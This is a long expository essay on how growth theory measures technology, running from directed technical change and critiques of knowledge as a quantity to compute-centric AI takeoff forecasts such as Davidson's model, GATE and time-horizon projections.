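Technology can also favour one input over another, by raising the multiplier on capital, a, or on labour, b. In *Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu (2002) identified two forces that lead companies to work on one multiplier more than the other. Under the price effect, inventions that help to make goods that need a scarce input are worth more, because those goods are expensive. The market size effect favours the abundant input, because an invention that works with it has more users.

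The price effect is stronger when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, so research raises the multiplier of the scarce input more, while the market size effect is stronger when σ is above 1. If a country accumulates capital much faster than its labour force grows, the ratio of a to b therefore changes too.

TFP combines a and b into one figure, which can hide differences between them. Suppose capital earns a third of income in two countries. In the first, a grows 3% a year and b is constant, while in the second, b grows 1.5% a year and a is constant. TFP initially grows 1% a year in both. But if σ is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck in the first country, capital's share of income shrinks, and TFP growth declines towards zero. In the second, capital can grow in step with the effective quantity of labour, and TFP growth can stay at 1% indefinitely.

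The Japanese economist Hirofumi Uzawa proved a general version of this in 1961. He showed that if output, capital, investment and consumption all grow at constant rates, those rates must be equal, and the effect of technology along that growth path can be written as a multiplier on labour alone. This is because people make capital out of output, so capital can keep up with output without help from technology. Labour grows only as fast as the population, so technology has to make up the difference.

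The theorem does not explain why an economy would get onto such a path, but Acemoglu gave a reason in another paper. When companies choose which technologies to develop, technical change becomes purely labour-augmenting in the long run. Until then, a also changes, and so do the shares of income that go to workers and owners of capital. A tax on capital income reduces labour's share at first and raises it later. An economist who tracked only TFP could not predict this reversal.

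Capital goods have become cheaper relative to consumer goods in the United States since the Second World War, which suggests that technology has been augmenting capital as well as labour. Most estimates of σ are below 1, and with σ below 1 a two-input economy can't have steady growth while a keeps rising. In 2024 Gregory Casey and Ryo Horii showed that an economy with a third input can, provided that the elasticity of substitution between capital and that input is exactly 1. They also showed that a single multiplier on labour reproduces output exactly on the balanced growth path but only approximately near it.

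### Stocks of knowledge in each industry

Economists have also divided technology by industry. Rachel Ngai and Roberto Samaniego (2011) gave each industry its own stock of knowledge and its own ideas production function. They traced lasting differences in productivity growth between industries mainly to differences in how their research works, such as how much researchers can build on earlier knowledge, rather than to differences in demand. Doi and Mino (2004), in *Technological Spillovers and Patterns of Growth with Sector-Specific R&D*, found that the pattern of growth in a two-sector model depends on how knowledge flows between the sectors.

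Ernest Liu and Song Ma (2024) mapped these flows with citations from tens of millions of patents. In their model, research in each sector builds on the knowledge stocks of other sectors, with a weight for each link. Suppose engineers who design medical scanners often use discoveries about computer chips, but chip designers rarely use discoveries about scanners. An extra chip researcher then eventually speeds up progress in both fields, while an extra scanner researcher speeds up progress only in scanners. Liu and Ma concluded that a government that cares about long-run growth should direct more research to the sectors at the centre of the network. Two countries with the same total research effort can therefore grow at different rates because they study different things.

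### When one number is enough

Li's two equations also show when several stocks can be treated as one. Suppose β₁₁ = 2, β₂₂ = 1 and, for simplicity, neither stock affects research on the other. If effort on each stock grows by 4% a year, then on the balanced growth path A₁ grows by 4/2 = 2% a year and A₂ by 4/1 = 4%.

Every time A₁ doubles, A₂ quadruples. If both start at 1, A₂ always equals A₁², so anyone who knows one stock can calculate the other. If output is proportional to A = A₁ × A₂, this index grows by 6% a year and satisfies Jones's equation with β = 4/6 = 0.67. The same holds for any number of stocks, even with links between them. As long as each stock grows at its own constant rate, each is a fixed power of every other, so one index is enough to track them all.

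The economy also has to return to this path after a disturbance. When all four β are positive, it does so if β₁₁ × β₂₂ is larger than β₁₂ × β₂₁, meaning that, taken together, the stocks hold back their own growth more than each other's. If β₁₁ × β₂₂ is smaller, a small lead in one stock compounds until growth in the other fades out.

The single index fails when the mix of research changes. Suppose researchers have always divided their effort equally between A₁ and A₂, and then permanently change the division, while total effort continues to grow by 4% a year. The last column gives the eventual level of A relative to its level if the shares had stayed equal.

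| Share of effort on A₁ | Growth of A₁ just after the change | Growth of A₂ | Growth of A | Eventual level of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 2% | 4% | 6% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 7.6% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 4.4% | 0.27 |

All three rows start with the same A and the same total effort, so Jones's equation gives 6% growth in each. Actual growth ranges from 4.4% to 7.6%.

The early gains are especially misleading in the middle row, where moving effort to A₂ makes A 9% higher after about 13 years than it would have been. But A₁ keeps falling further behind, so the advantage is gone after 37 years, and A eventually settles 20% below its old path. An economist who judged the change by its first decade would wrongly recommend it to a government that wanted the highest long-run technology level.

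A single index would still work however the mix changed, but only under a much stricter condition. As A rises, both kinds of research would have to get harder at the same rate, whichever stock caused the rise, and a researcher would have to add the same percentage to A in either field. This requires all four β to be equal. Li worked out long-run growth for that case, and the formula has the same form as in Jones's one-stock model.

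The mix of research in the United States changed during the decades that economists use to estimate β. Total research spending stayed fairly steady as a share of GDP, but Ha and Howitt show that the share for purposes other than space and defence rose throughout the second half of the twentieth century. If this civilian research adds more to measured productivity than a weapons programme does, growth held up partly because the mix improved. An estimate of β based on total effort would then be too low.

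## Critics who deny that knowledge is a quantity (1982–2023)

Li replaced one stock of knowledge with several, but each is still a number that can double. Some economists object to this too, because they think a body of knowledge has no size for A to measure.

Ian Steedman questioned the measurement of knowledge in *On 'Measuring' Knowledge in New (Endogenous) Growth Theory*, a chapter of *Old and New Growth Theories* (2003). In *Über das Wachstum im Wissen vom Wissen im Wachstum* (2006), Kurz, at the University of Graz, searched growth models from Solow's onwards for the unit in which each one measures knowledge and found none. Citing Steedman, he argued that it makes no sense to talk about marginal products or returns to scale without a cardinal measure.

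Kenneth Boulding had noticed in 1966 that knowledge lacked a unit. He wanted one, and suggested calling it the "wit" by analogy with the bit. Forty years later, Kurz thought the situation had hardly changed. Bits are not a good measure of knowledge, because a page of random letters takes more bits to store than a page of chemistry. Whether compute gives A a better unit is a separate question.

*Classical Economics and Modern Theory* (Kurz and Salvadori, 2003) reprints a 1997 lecture in which Kurz imagined Adam Smith and David Ricardo on a committee assessing the new growth models. Kurz has Smith say "No comment!" after observing that these models treat knowledge as measurable and everlasting, "like perennial capital".

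### Adding up what people know

Suppose Ann can make bread, cheese and soap, and Ben can make cheese, soap and candles. Their lists add up to six skills. Four skills belong to at least one of them (the union), and two belong to both (the intersection). Now Ann teaches Ben to bake bread. The sum rises from six to seven, the union stays at four, and the intersection rises from two to three. Their knowledge has grown by 17%, 0% or 50%, depending on the definition.

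Kurz raised the choice between union and intersection in the published version of the essay, in the conference volume *Studien zur Entwicklung der ökonomischen Theorie XXVI* (Harada, Helmstädter and colleagues, 2011). If "social" knowledge means what all members of a society know, it should be the intersection. The economic historian Joel Mokyr chose the union in *The Gifts of Athena* (2002) and treated the cost of accessing other people's knowledge separately. The union suits a model of discovery better, since teaching Ben to bake is not a discovery. But it can overstate what a society can produce, because a bakery can use only the recipes its bakers can obtain.

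In his first growth model, from 1986, Romer calculated society's knowledge by adding up the knowledge of every company, and he assumed the companies were identical. If 100 companies all know the same 50 things, the formula gives 5,000 units of knowledge. Kurz objected to this multiple counting. It also undermines the model's main mechanism, in which each company benefits from what the others know, because the others know nothing that it doesn't.

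Even if the companies know equal amounts of different things, Kurz argued, those differences can't explain the benefit, because they have no economic effect in the model. Romer's 1990 model avoids double counting because it counts each design once, no matter how many engineers have read the patent.

Counting knowledge also requires a rule for ideas that people abandon. Chemists once believed that burning objects release a substance called phlogiston, and it is unclear whether chemistry lost an item of knowledge or gained one when they gave up this theory. Kurz thought that knowing a theory to be false can be as valuable as knowing another to be true, so rejected ideas arguably belong in the total. Contradictions cause a similar problem, because if two doctors hold opposite theories about an illness, the union of their knowledge contains both.

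Reiter (2005), in *Knowledge, Discovery and Growth*, tried to build a stock of knowledge from explicit definitions. He represented what a person knows as a finite set of English sentences, grouping equivalent sentences together as one idea. The set can include false beliefs, such as a person's belief that he saw a flying saucer. Reiter accepted that a measure of such a set would generally have several dimensions, one for each kind of knowledge, but he settled for the number of ideas because existing growth models use a single number.

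To show how fast knowledge grows, Reiter counted pages and articles in computer science. The counts grew by about 10% a year between 1958 and 1990, a 21-fold increase. They measure the growth of knowledge only if the number of ideas per page stayed roughly constant. Even then, an article that introduces a much faster way to sort data counts the same as one that describes a minor variation on it. Reiter's definition handles overlap well, but the number it produces doesn't show how useful the ideas are.

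### Know-how and routines

A set of sentences also leaves out skills that nobody can fully describe. *The knowledge economy/society* (Oxley, Walker and colleagues, 2008) discusses the growth economist Peter Howitt's definition of knowledge as the ability to carry out procedures that change material objects in predictable ways. On this view, a book is a tool, and a reader who learns from it creates knowledge much as its author did. Some knowledge is tacit, existing only in people's minds or in an organisation's routines.

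Oxley and colleagues add that routines can let an organisation do things that no single member understands in detail. In that case, even the combined knowledge of its members understates what the organisation knows. Howitt, whose models contain stocks of knowledge, conceded that economists had no generally accepted measure of the stock of technological knowledge or of how fast old knowledge becomes obsolete.

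Mokyr distinguished propositional knowledge (beliefs about how nature works) from prescriptive knowledge (instructions for doing things). Around 1800 the French confectioner Nicolas Appert developed a way to preserve food by heating it in sealed containers, more than half a century before Louis Pasteur's research on microbes explained why it worked. Mokyr called the understanding behind a technique its epistemic base. If the base is narrow, people can use the technique but have to improve it mostly by trial and error. Pasteur's explanation made later research on preservation easier, though it didn't by itself increase the amount of food canned.

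In Jones's equation, a single A determines both how much people can produce and how easily researchers make progress. Mokyr's distinction between understanding and techniques suggests using at least two numbers. Li's model can accommodate this, with A₁ for understanding, A₂ for techniques, and a negative β₂₁ because better understanding speeds up research on techniques. Economists can therefore answer the part of this objection that concerns how many dimensions knowledge has without giving up on quantities, but they would still have to say what it means for understanding to double.

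Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter disagreed with growth theory about how companies use technology. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), they described companies that follow routines and look for better ones mainly when profits are poor. In their account, a company searches for routines close to its own or copies a rival's, so its technology depends on its history.

Suppose someone discovers a way of kneading dough by hand that raises a bakery's output by 10%. In a low-wage country where all bakeries knead by hand, A rises by 10%. In a high-wage country where bakeries knead by machine, A stays the same, although bakers there can read about the new method too. If wages in the first country later rise enough that its bakeries buy machines, they lose the 10% gain, even though nobody has forgotten the method. The discovery improved one technique, whereas a rise in Solow's A increases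 output from every combination of ovens and bakers.

Nelson and Winter simulated an economy of such companies and compared it with Solow's data for 1909–1949. The companies shared no production function, but their simulated totals resembled Solow's series and closely fitted a Cobb–Douglas function. Their result, like Fisher's simulations, shows that economists can calculate a well-behaved A for an economy that has no single A.

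A later working paper, *An Agenda for Formal Growth Theory*, describes most early formal growth models as "mute or incoherent" about the sources of technical advance. Romer and Jones did specify research as a source. But in their models all researchers build on the same technology level, A, while in Nelson and Winter's each company starts from its own technique.

### Ideas that combine

Martin Weitzman objected in *Recombinant Growth* (1998) that Romer's equation misrepresents how people find ideas. He thought research felt "somewhat different from prospecting for petroleum", because new ideas come from combining old ones. His example was an agricultural research station, where breeders cross existing plant varieties to get new ones.

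A hundred ideas can form 4,950 pairs and 200 can form 19,900, so doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If researchers could try every pair, and a fixed share of pairs worked, the growth of ideas would keep accelerating. Weitzman noted that growth doesn't behave like this and concluded that something else must limit it.

In Weitzman's model, the cost of turning a promising combination into something usable limits growth. The number of possible pairs of ideas rises with the square of the number of ideas, but the resources for developing them rise only in proportion to that number. Eventually researchers have far more candidates than they can develop. Growth then equals the share of income that society invests in development multiplied by a constant. If the share is 10% and the constant is 0.2, growth is 2% a year. Weitzman pointed out that this resembles the Harrod–Domar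 model, which Solow had set out to replace.

Kurz complained that Weitzman, too, counts ideas and gives them all the same weight. Equal weights are a problem because the value of an idea depends on which other ideas exist. A petrol engine is worth more to a society that also has rubber tyres and roads. Romer could use a count in his 1990 model because he assumed there were no such effects. When ideas complement one another, two societies with the same number of ideas can produce very different amounts.

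### Measuring ideas by what they do

Growth economists can answer many of these objections by treating A as a measure of how much people can produce with the ideas they have, as Solow originally did, rather than as a count of ideas.

In 1988, Robert Lucas measured skill by output. In his model, a worker with skill h produces as much as two workers with skill h/2. Kurz objected that Lucas provided no cardinal measure of skill and that Lucas himself called human capital an "admittedly unobservable force". But Lucas's definition does provide a scale. A carpenter who makes as many chairs as two apprentices has twice the skill of either, regardless of what she knows.

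This gives A a unit, but it doesn't explain why the effect of research on A should follow Jones's equation. Samuel Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) offers an explanation. In a simplified version of his model, each unit of research effort finds one new technique, whose productivity is random. Producers ignore most new techniques because they are worse than the one already in use, so A is the productivity of the best technique found so far.

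Suppose productivity follows a Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a new technique's productivity exceeds x is x^(−θ) for any x above 1. The parameter θ describes how rare very good techniques are. If θ is 3, one technique in 1,000 has a productivity above 10, and one in 8,000 has a productivity above 20.

After N draws, the best technique is typically near the level that one draw in N exceeds. Setting A^(−θ) equal to 1/N gives

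A = N^(1/θ)

With θ = 3, A is about 10 after 1,000 draws, 20 after 8,000 and 40 after 64,000. Going from 10 to 20 takes 7,000 draws, and going from 20 to 40 takes 56,000.

Now suppose that researchers make R draws a year, so dN/dt = R. Since N = A^θ, raising A by a small amount takes θ · A^(θ−1) times that amount in extra draws. Therefore

dA/dt = (1/θ) · R · A^(1−θ)

This is Jones's ideas production function with λ = 1, δ = 1/θ and β = θ. Ideas get harder to find because, as the current technique improves, a new one is less likely to surpass it.

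Kortum wanted to explain why research employment had risen for decades while the number of patents stayed roughly flat. After N draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/N. If research effort grows at a constant rate, N eventually grows at the same rate, and the number of records per year stays constant. Counting records requires only the order of the techniques, so this part of the argument works even with an ordinal measure. Predicting output growth also requires the size of each improvement. With θ = 3, a new record exceeds the old one by 50% on average, however high the old one was.

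In this model, overlap between people's knowledge no longer matters, because the best entry on a list stays the same if it appears twice. Researchers who duplicate one another's work do waste effort, though, which would put λ below 1. Economists don't have to decide whether phlogiston counts as knowledge, because a theory matters only for what it helps people produce. They can also ask which techniques producers are able to use, instead of choosing between union and intersection.

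But θ depends on the scale of A, just as β did for computer chips, so Kortum's argument supports a particular value of β only if output sets that scale.

Taken literally, the model also fits some technologies badly. Bloom and colleagues' figures gave a β of 0.2 for Moore's law. If θ were 0.2, half of all successful draws would multiply the transistor count by 32 or more, but chip makers raised it in much smaller steps.

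The model can still work if researchers improve many parts of a chip separately. Suppose density is the product of 15 features, each with θ = 3 and an equal share of research. Each feature improves in proportion to N^(1/3), so density improves in proportion to N^5, and β is 1/5, or 0.2. A low β may then mean that a technology has many parts that can be improved separately, even if good ideas about each part are rare.

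### Thin tails and a vast number of recipes

Steady growth in Kortum's model depends on the Pareto distribution, which has a thick tail. With θ = 3, a technique twice as good as any given one is always eight times rarer. In a thin-tailed distribution, large improvements become rarer much faster.

If draws come from an exponential distribution, in which the probability of exceeding x is e^(−x), the best of N draws, A, is about ln N. That is 6.9 for 1,000 draws and 13.8 for a million, so doubling A requires squaring the number of draws. If N grows by 4% a year, A gains 0.04 every year, and its percentage growth falls towards zero.

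Charles Jones showed in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023) how combining ideas can restore steady growth. Researchers discover ingredients, and any subset of the ingredients is a possible recipe, so N ingredients make 2^N recipes. If the value of a recipe follows the exponential distribution, the value of the best recipe, A, is about ln(2^N), or 0.69 × N. Doubling the number of ingredients therefore doubles A. Going from 10 ingredients to 20, for example, raises the number of recipes from about a thousand to about a million and A from 6.9 to 13.9.

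The table shows what happens when N grows by 4% a year.

| | Pareto tail | Exponential tail |
|---|---|---|
| N separate draws | A grows by 4/θ % a year | A gains a constant amount each year |
| 2^N recipes from N ingredients | A's growth rate keeps rising | A grows by 4% a year |

Only two of the four cases give steady growth, and moving to the other row or column changes the prediction completely. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, remark that models of combinatorial search can easily produce explosive growth. They avoid it by keeping Romer's equation and considering only changes in a steady growth rate. This is a reasonable way to study modest changes, but such a model can't be used to determine whether growth would explode.

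In Jones's version, A is proportional to the number of ingredients, so β depends on how hard it is to discover an ingredient. If each researcher finds a fixed number per year, β is 1. For β to be 3.1, finding an ingredient would have to get about four times harder each time the number of ingredients doubled. In Kortum's version, the same β comes from the rarity of good techniques. Data on research effort and TFP aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

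The explanations differ on which improvements in research would matter. In Kortum's version, R doubles if researchers test techniques twice as fast. Jones's result assumes that researchers can already find the best of all possible recipes, so only new ingredients raise A. This assumption is demanding because 300 ingredients allow more recipes than there are atoms in the observable universe, and researchers would need a way to rule out nearly all of them without a trial. If they can test only a limited number each year, as in Weitzman's model, the top row of the table applies again.

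Agrawal and colleagues divide research into four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing. They multiply the productivities of the four stages, so a tool that doubles the productivity of design leaves overall productivity unchanged if testing becomes half as productive.

### Growth by addition

Actual economies may fit the upper right cell of the table, in which A gains a constant amount each year. In *Additive Growth* (2022), Thomas Philippon compared constant yearly gains in TFP with constant percentage growth, using postwar American data and longer series for 23 countries. He found that constant gains generally fitted better, with occasional breaks when the yearly gain changed.

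Suppose TFP starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year. It initially grows by 2% a year, but after 70 years it has reached 240 and grows by 0.8%. An economist who expected 2% growth every year would have predicted 400 and would see a serious slowdown, even though TFP still rose by 2 points every year.

The figures in Bloom and colleagues fit this pattern less well, because they imply that the yearly gain in American TFP has risen by about 70% since the 1930s. An early break, such as the one Philippon places around the 1930s, could explain part of the rise.

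Jones's equation gives constant gains only if R^λ grows at the same rate as A^(β−1). With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, research effort would have to grow 2.1 times as fast as TFP, so its growth would have to slow as TFP growth declined. With thin tails and separate draws, constant growth in research effort is enough to produce constant gains. Philippon's finding therefore gives some support to thin tails, although TFP reflects more than ideas.

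The finding also depends on how A enters the production function. Suppose TFP rises in a straight line from 1 to 2 over 50 years and to 3 over the next 50. In a Cobb–Douglas economy where capital has an exponent of one third, a multiplier on labour alone must equal TFP^(3/2) to produce the same output. That multiplier rises from 1 to 2.8 and then to 5.2, so its gains increase while those in TFP stay constant. Philippon's evidence is about TFP and doesn't show that knowledge itself grows by addition.

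### What an output-based A leaves out

Defining A by its effect on output works well for describing what people can produce today. But Jones's equation also uses A to predict how productive research will be, and this definition is not enough for that.

Within Kortum's model, A is enough for this purpose. If A is 10 and θ is 3, one draw in 1,000 will beat the best technique, whether researchers found that technique by luck after 100 draws or needed 5,000. But this holds only while the distribution of possible techniques stays the same. Suppose a scientific discovery doubles the productivity of every technique that researchers find from now on. One draw in 125 then beats the existing best technique, so research succeeds eight times as often, but A is still 10 on the day of the discovery. Pasteur's work on microbes may have affected food preservation in this way. Mokyr's objection therefore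 still applies to forecasts, because two societies with the same A may understand their techniques to very different degrees.

Weitzman's combinations cause the same difficulty. An idea that is useless on its own adds nothing to A until someone discovers what it combines with. Jones's model includes such ideas as ingredients, but it treats all ingredients alike and draws the value of each recipe independently. It therefore can't represent a society that has discovered nearly everything it needs for a particular invention.

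Nelson and Winter's objection also still applies, because "the best technique" has to mean the same thing for every producer. A bakery may do best to knead by hand when wages are low but use machines when they are high. An economist can calculate A at current wages, but can't infer from it what would happen at very different ones. Kortum's model also assumes that researchers draw from the same distribution wherever they start, while Nelson and Winter's companies search near what they already know.

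Finally, people do lose know-how, but the best technique on a growing list never gets worse. If the only company that can carry out the best technique closes, producers have to fall back on the second best. With θ = 3, they would lose a quarter of their productivity on average. The loss depends on how good the second-best technique is, which can differ widely between two economies with the same A.

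## Effective compute takes the place of A (2020–2025)

Economists set the scale of A by measuring output, while AI forecasters measure software progress by how much computing it saves. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at the AI company OpenAI, made an influential early measurement in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They worked out how many operations developers needed in later years to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a neural network that set a record in 2012 for recognising objects in photographs. By 2019 the number had fallen by a factor of 44, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

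This measure avoids several objections to a stock of knowledge, because nobody has to count ideas or decide whether a disproven theory like phlogiston is one. But the factor of 44 comes from one level of accuracy on one task. A forecaster who uses it as A has to assume that it also applies to other tasks and to much larger networks.

Ajeya Cotra used the measurement in her 2020 forecast, the biological anchors report. She estimated, largely from comparisons with the human brain, how many operations it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy using only 2020 software. She counted later software progress as extra operations. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a training run, each dollar buys 10^18 operations, and software is 8 times as efficient as in 2020. The run uses 10^27 physical operations, which count as 8 × 10^27 operations with 2020 software. According to *AI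 Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the two best-known models that followed, Davidson's and GATE, used the same method.

### From operations to automated tasks

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, added growth economics in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned for doing it in 2020.

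He first estimated how much effective compute had to grow for AI to go from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing all of them. His best guess was 10,000-fold, from 10^32 to 10^36 training operations with 2020 software.

Davidson acknowledged that the evidence for this gap was weak. The language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as its predecessor GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which suggests about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence in humans suggested about two orders of magnitude. He considered anything from one to eight plausible.

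The model also needs thresholds for other levels of automation, and its code derives them by formula from the two above. If a user makes full automation a thousand times harder than Davidson thought but leaves 20% automation unchanged, the formula makes 5% automation about twelve times easier, and the surge of investment that the model triggers at 6% arrives about two and a half years earlier. This link has some justification, because if tasks differ widely in difficulty above the 20% mark, they may also differ widely below it. But a user who changes the threshold for full automation could easily change the thresholds below 20% without noticing.

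Davidson then estimated the speed. Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of three quantities:

software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

When quantities multiply, their continuous growth rates add. In an example from the longer *Takeoff speeds report*, spending grows at 30% a year and the other two factors grow at 40% each, so effective compute grows at 110%. At that rate, it grows a millionfold in about 13 years.

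Once AI can do part of the research, these growth rates rise. If AI takes over half of all research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of it. Adding more AIs raises the total further, but the tasks left to people become a bottleneck. Davidson's best guess implies an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about two thirds, at which even an unlimited number of AIs would raise the total only eightfold. If AI could do 75% of the tasks, the limit would be 64-fold. Computing power for experiments can also become a bottleneck in software research.

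### Jones's equation, once for software and once for hardware

Davidson modeled how research leads to progress using two semi-endogenous growth models, one for software and one for hardware, which he fitted to past data on research spending. Each doubling of cumulative spending on software research was associated with about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. For hardware, each doubling of spending was associated with about 5 doublings of operations per dollar.

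These figures translate directly into β. Let X be all software research done so far, and let A = X^1.25. X grows each year by that year's research effort, R, so

dA/dt = 1.25 · R · X^0.25

Since X = A^0.8, the last term equals A^0.2, which gives

dA/dt = 1.25 · R · A^0.2

This is Jones's ideas production function with λ = 1 and β = 0.8. The same steps give a β of 0.2 for hardware, which matches the value implied by Bloom and colleagues' figures for Moore's law. (The full model also includes a penalty for duplicated research, which puts λ below 1.)

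The software estimate is much less secure than the hardware estimate, which is based on decades of price data. In most measurements, software efficiency doubled every one to two years, but Davidson followed Cotra in assuming that the software relevant to general AI improved more slowly, doubling every 2.5 years. He also called his estimate of the growth in software research spending shaky. If efficiency had doubled every year, the same spending would have produced about 3.1 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research instead of 1.25, and β would be about 0.3. The doubling time matters because, with fixed computing power, progress accelerates only if λ/β exceeds 1.

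### The forecast and how it fared

Davidson's simplest calculation, which assumed no help from AI, gave a takeoff of about 8 years. Developers could cover one order of magnitude by using a larger share of the world's chips in a single training run, and the other three would take between two and three years each. A more careful treatment of human investment raised the estimate to 12 years. Accounting for AI automating part of the research and the economy then lowered it to 5.

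Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs, and the median takeoff lasted 3 years. It was shorter than 5 years because he had allowed for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work, and because he had discarded simulations in which AI could already have automated more than a small part of the economy. Discarding these reduced the typical gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. The middle 80% of simulated takeoffs lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years. After adjusting for what the model left out, Davidson kept 3 years as his own median but widened the range to 0.3–20 years.

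The results depended most on the amount of compute needed for full automation and on the size of the gap. The next most important factors were the penalty for duplicated research, which corresponds to λ, and the returns to software research, which correspond to λ/β.

The median date for full automation was 2043. An undated *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045, with a median takeoff of 3.6 years. Both dates are from early 2023, and one of the inputs soon proved badly wrong. According to a passage quoted in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and operations per dollar but assumed software efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%. A 2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecast, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judged that a date around the 2050s no longer seemed plausible.

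Using the higher figure in Davidson's simplest calculation, with nothing else changed, shortens the takeoff from about 8 years to about 4, even with no automation of research. The passage attributes Cotra's low figure mainly to the AlexNet measurement. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and later research found that the apparent speed of progress differs by a factor of ten between hard tasks and easy ones, where developers have already made most of the obvious efficiency gains.

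### GATE

*GATE* (2025), a model by the research institute Epoch AI, has the same core, with one Jones-type equation for hardware efficiency, H, and another for software efficiency, S. In both, Epoch AI measured research effort by spending so that the model would not have to track human and AI researchers separately.

Epoch AI added ceilings, because neither chips nor algorithms can improve forever. The growth rate shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance to the ceiling, measured in orders of magnitude. If software can become at most a million times as efficient as at the start, growth falls to half its unconstrained rate when software is a thousand times as efficient.

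In the model, a better algorithm immediately raises the effective compute of every chip already installed, while a better chip design helps only when someone buys the new chips. Software and hardware improvements that both double operations per dollar therefore have different effects over the next few years. The model's stock of chips loses about 30% of its capacity each year to wear and obsolescence.

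As in Davidson's model, AI automates more tasks as training runs grow. Between a lower and an upper threshold, every tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share of tasks. Users can also run a trained system for longer on each task. In one of Epoch AI's examples, using 100 times as much computing power per task has the same effect as making the training run ten times as large. Extra running time can replace only a limited amount of training.

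GATE differs from Davidson's model mainly in how investment is decided. Davidson assumed that investment surges once people notice what AI can do. In GATE, an imaginary planner divides output between consumption, chips, research and other capital to make people as well off as possible over time. This makes the model more consistent as economics, but it provides no new evidence that software progress can be summarised in one number. Epoch AI lists among the model's limitations that effective compute "reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension".

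### Time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, replaced the share of automated tasks with something that researchers had measured. The evaluation group METR times how long skilled people take to complete software tasks, and then finds the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time. This length, the AI's time horizon, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Whitfill and colleagues write it as

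Y = F(A · C)

where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. A follows Jones's equation, but the only research input is the compute that developers spend on experiments. In the long run, A then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of that compute.

To find the shape of F, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Developers had trained each family with a single set of algorithms, so A was constant within it. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute along roughly straight lines, with similar slopes in both families. This would be expected if better algorithms work like a fixed multiple of compute, but the researchers note that other theoretical models could predict the same pattern. The lines also levelled off somewhat among the largest models. With only two families to compare, the researchers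 did not consider the evidence decisive.

The estimated slope of log time horizon against log effective compute is about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute gives about 2.8 times the time horizon. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, which requires effective compute to grow about 14-fold. Algorithms improved by an estimated 3.5-fold a year, so physical compute would have to grow about fourfold a year to supply the rest.

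The model's main prediction is that if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. Using OpenAI's projections of its spending, the model predicts that AI will reach a one-month horizon in 2033, instead of the 2029 that the simple trend suggests. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

These delays depend on leaving research labour out of the equation for A, which rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption. The paper acknowledges this. It also reports a version that includes human researchers, using an estimate from other work that labour accounts for about two thirds of the research input. In that version, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. But it does not let AI add to research labour, which is the possibility that matters most in Davidson's model.

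### What each symbol stands for

| | Romer (1990) | Jones (1995) | Davidson | *GATE* | Whitfill and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology level | A, the number of designs | A, the stock of ideas | Software efficiency | S, software efficiency | A, algorithmic efficiency |
| What it multiplies | Labour, in effect | Labour | Physical compute | Physical compute | C, training compute |
| What this produces | Goods | Goods | Automated tasks and AI workers | Automated tasks and AI workers | Y, the time horizon |
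| Research effort | H, researchers' human capital | Number of researchers | Work by people and AI, and compute for experiments | Research spending | E, compute for experiments |
| λ | 1 | Above 0, at most 1 | Below 1 | Set by the user | Above 0 |
| β | 0 | Above 0 | About 0.8 for software if λ is 1 | Set by the user (written φ) | Above 0 |
| Does a higher technology level increase research effort? | No | No | Yes, through AI researchers | Only through higher output and investment | No |

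The same letter can stand for different quantities in different models. In GATE, A is ordinary TFP, which Epoch AI holds constant. In the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, A is the level of automation. H is human capital in Romer's model and hardware efficiency in GATE.

The largest change is in the third row. People can count goods without the theory, but doubling software efficiency doubles effective compute by definition. The practical effect of that doubling depends on a second function, which converts effective compute into automated tasks or time horizons. Davidson had to guess this function, while Whitfill and colleagues estimated it from two families of models.

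### One number with two jobs

In Davidson's model, better software makes trained systems more capable, because a training run on the same chips uses more effective compute. It also increases the number of AI systems doing research, because the same chips can run more copies of a trained system.

Suppose software efficiency doubles while the number of chips stays fixed. The largest training run doubles in effective size, which covers about 8% of a gap of four orders of magnitude on a log scale. Chips that could run a million AI researchers can also run two million.

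The chips used to train an AI could then run many copies of it. Davidson estimated that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10^16 operations a second to run with 2020 software. Chips that complete a training run of 10^36 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about four months, perform 10^29 operations a second. After training, they could run 10^13 copies, or ten trillion. Davidson gives the same figure and compares it with the tens of thousands of people then working on software for leading AI systems.

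The AI part of R rises with A, which adds a feedback that the equations of Romer and Jones lack. It resembles the historical feedback from technology to population, but a population takes decades to grow, while new copies of an AI need only spare chips.

A single number can measure effective compute for both training systems and running them only if an improvement helps equally with both. Romer's count of designs also had two uses and rested on a similar assumption.

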